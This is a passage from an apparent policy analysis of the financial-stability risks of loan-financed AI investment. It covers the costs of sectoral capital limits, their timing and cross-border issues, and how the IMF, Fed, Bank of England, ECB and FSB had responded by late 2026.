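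A rough comparison also favors some caution. If limits on leverage canceled 2 percent of the roughly $730 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026, about $15 billion of spending would be lost. The IMF's worst case is a loss of up to 1.3 percent of world output, or around $1.6 trillion in a year. If the limits also lowered the chance of that worst case by one percentage point, the expected benefit would about equal the lost spending. Nobody knows whether limits would lower the chance by that much, and they would probably do more to make a crash less damaging than to make it less likely.

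The objection is stronger for hard sector limits, which would hurt neoclouds and small developers most. These companies depend on loans, while hyperscalers can sell more bonds. The limits could therefore leave a few giant companies with even more of the market.

Timing also matters, because if regulators announced a strict limit while investors were already nervous, banks might refuse to renew existing loans and set off the correction that the limit was supposed to contain. Applying the rule only to new loans and phasing it in over a few years would reduce that risk, although banks could rush to lend before the rule took effect. Regulators could also design the extra capital as a buffer and let banks use it in a downturn, as Switzerland did in March 2020.

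If a country acted alone, its banks might also lose business to foreign banks. The Basel rules address this problem for general capital buffers by requiring foreign banks to apply the host country's buffer to their loans there. Regulators would need a similar agreement for AI loans.

### Official responses since October

So far, authorities have mostly responded with warnings and measurement. The IMF's member countries discussed AI at the October 17 meeting of the International Monetary and Financial Committee, their main steering body. Lawder (2026) reported in *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* that the United States had pressed the others to call AI "super intelligence". The final statement used "advanced intelligence technologies", and the committee's chair said all members had agreed on that wording.

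The committee warned that uncertainty about these technologies could worsen existing vulnerabilities, according to IANS's *IMF warns global economic risks persist* (2026). The article lists calls for sound public finances, independent central banks and more transparent government debt, but no call to limit AI borrowing.

The US Federal Reserve published its estimate of banks' AI exposure on November 13. According to 赵, 87 percent of respondents to the Fed's financial stability survey named AI as an important risk for the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50 percent in May. Measuring exposure is a necessary first step, but no sectoral capital requirement or lending limit for AI appears to have followed by early December. Two other US bank regulators had already moved in the opposite direction in December 2025, when they withdrew the 2013 guidance on risky corporate loans.

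The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised concerns similar to the IMF's in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress was becoming more likely to spread. Britain does not appear to have responded with an AI-specific capital requirement either. The Bank plans to lower capital requirements for some domestic banks while it watches how the system would cope if investors turned against AI, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026).

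A regulator can lower general capital requirements without contradicting the IMF's advice if it raises requirements for the risky sector. But the increase may not offset the cut. For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a cut of one percentage point frees £1 billion of capital. If £5 billion of those assets were AI loans with a 100 percent weight, raising the weight to 150 percent at a 13 percent capital ratio would require only about £325 million more capital.

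The Bank of England has gone further on nonbanks. In December 2025 it began a stress test of private markets, in which private credit and private equity firms, banks and institutional investors work through the same downturn. The test could show whether several lenders are counting on the same buyers or credit lines, which no firm can see by itself.

European Union law gives euro area authorities a suitable tool. National authorities can require banks to hold a sectoral buffer against some types of loan, including loans to particular industries, and France used this power for its 2023 measure. The ECB's work on American technology bonds and pension funds' possible losses produced analysis and warnings but no rule changes.

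In August, before the IMF's warning, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, warned of a possible disorderly correction in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). The board returned to the subject in Basel on November 16 and 17. Its members said that if AI valuations or revenue fell short, borrowers could struggle to repay and some might default, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). A year earlier, the board had worried mainly about the prices of AI shares.

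The board made AI and nonbanks two of its priorities for 2027. For nonbanks, members discussed improving risk analysis, filling data gaps, sharing information between supervisors and checking whether countries had followed earlier recommendations, including those of July 2025 on nonbank leverage. 日本時事新聞 reports no proposal to limit AI lending. The board had published 12 practices for AI in October, but they cover how banks and other financial firms use the technology, not their lending to the companies that build it. The board plans to publish its 2027 work program early in the year. Its recommendations are not binding, so national regulators or the European Union would still have to adopt any limit on AI lending.
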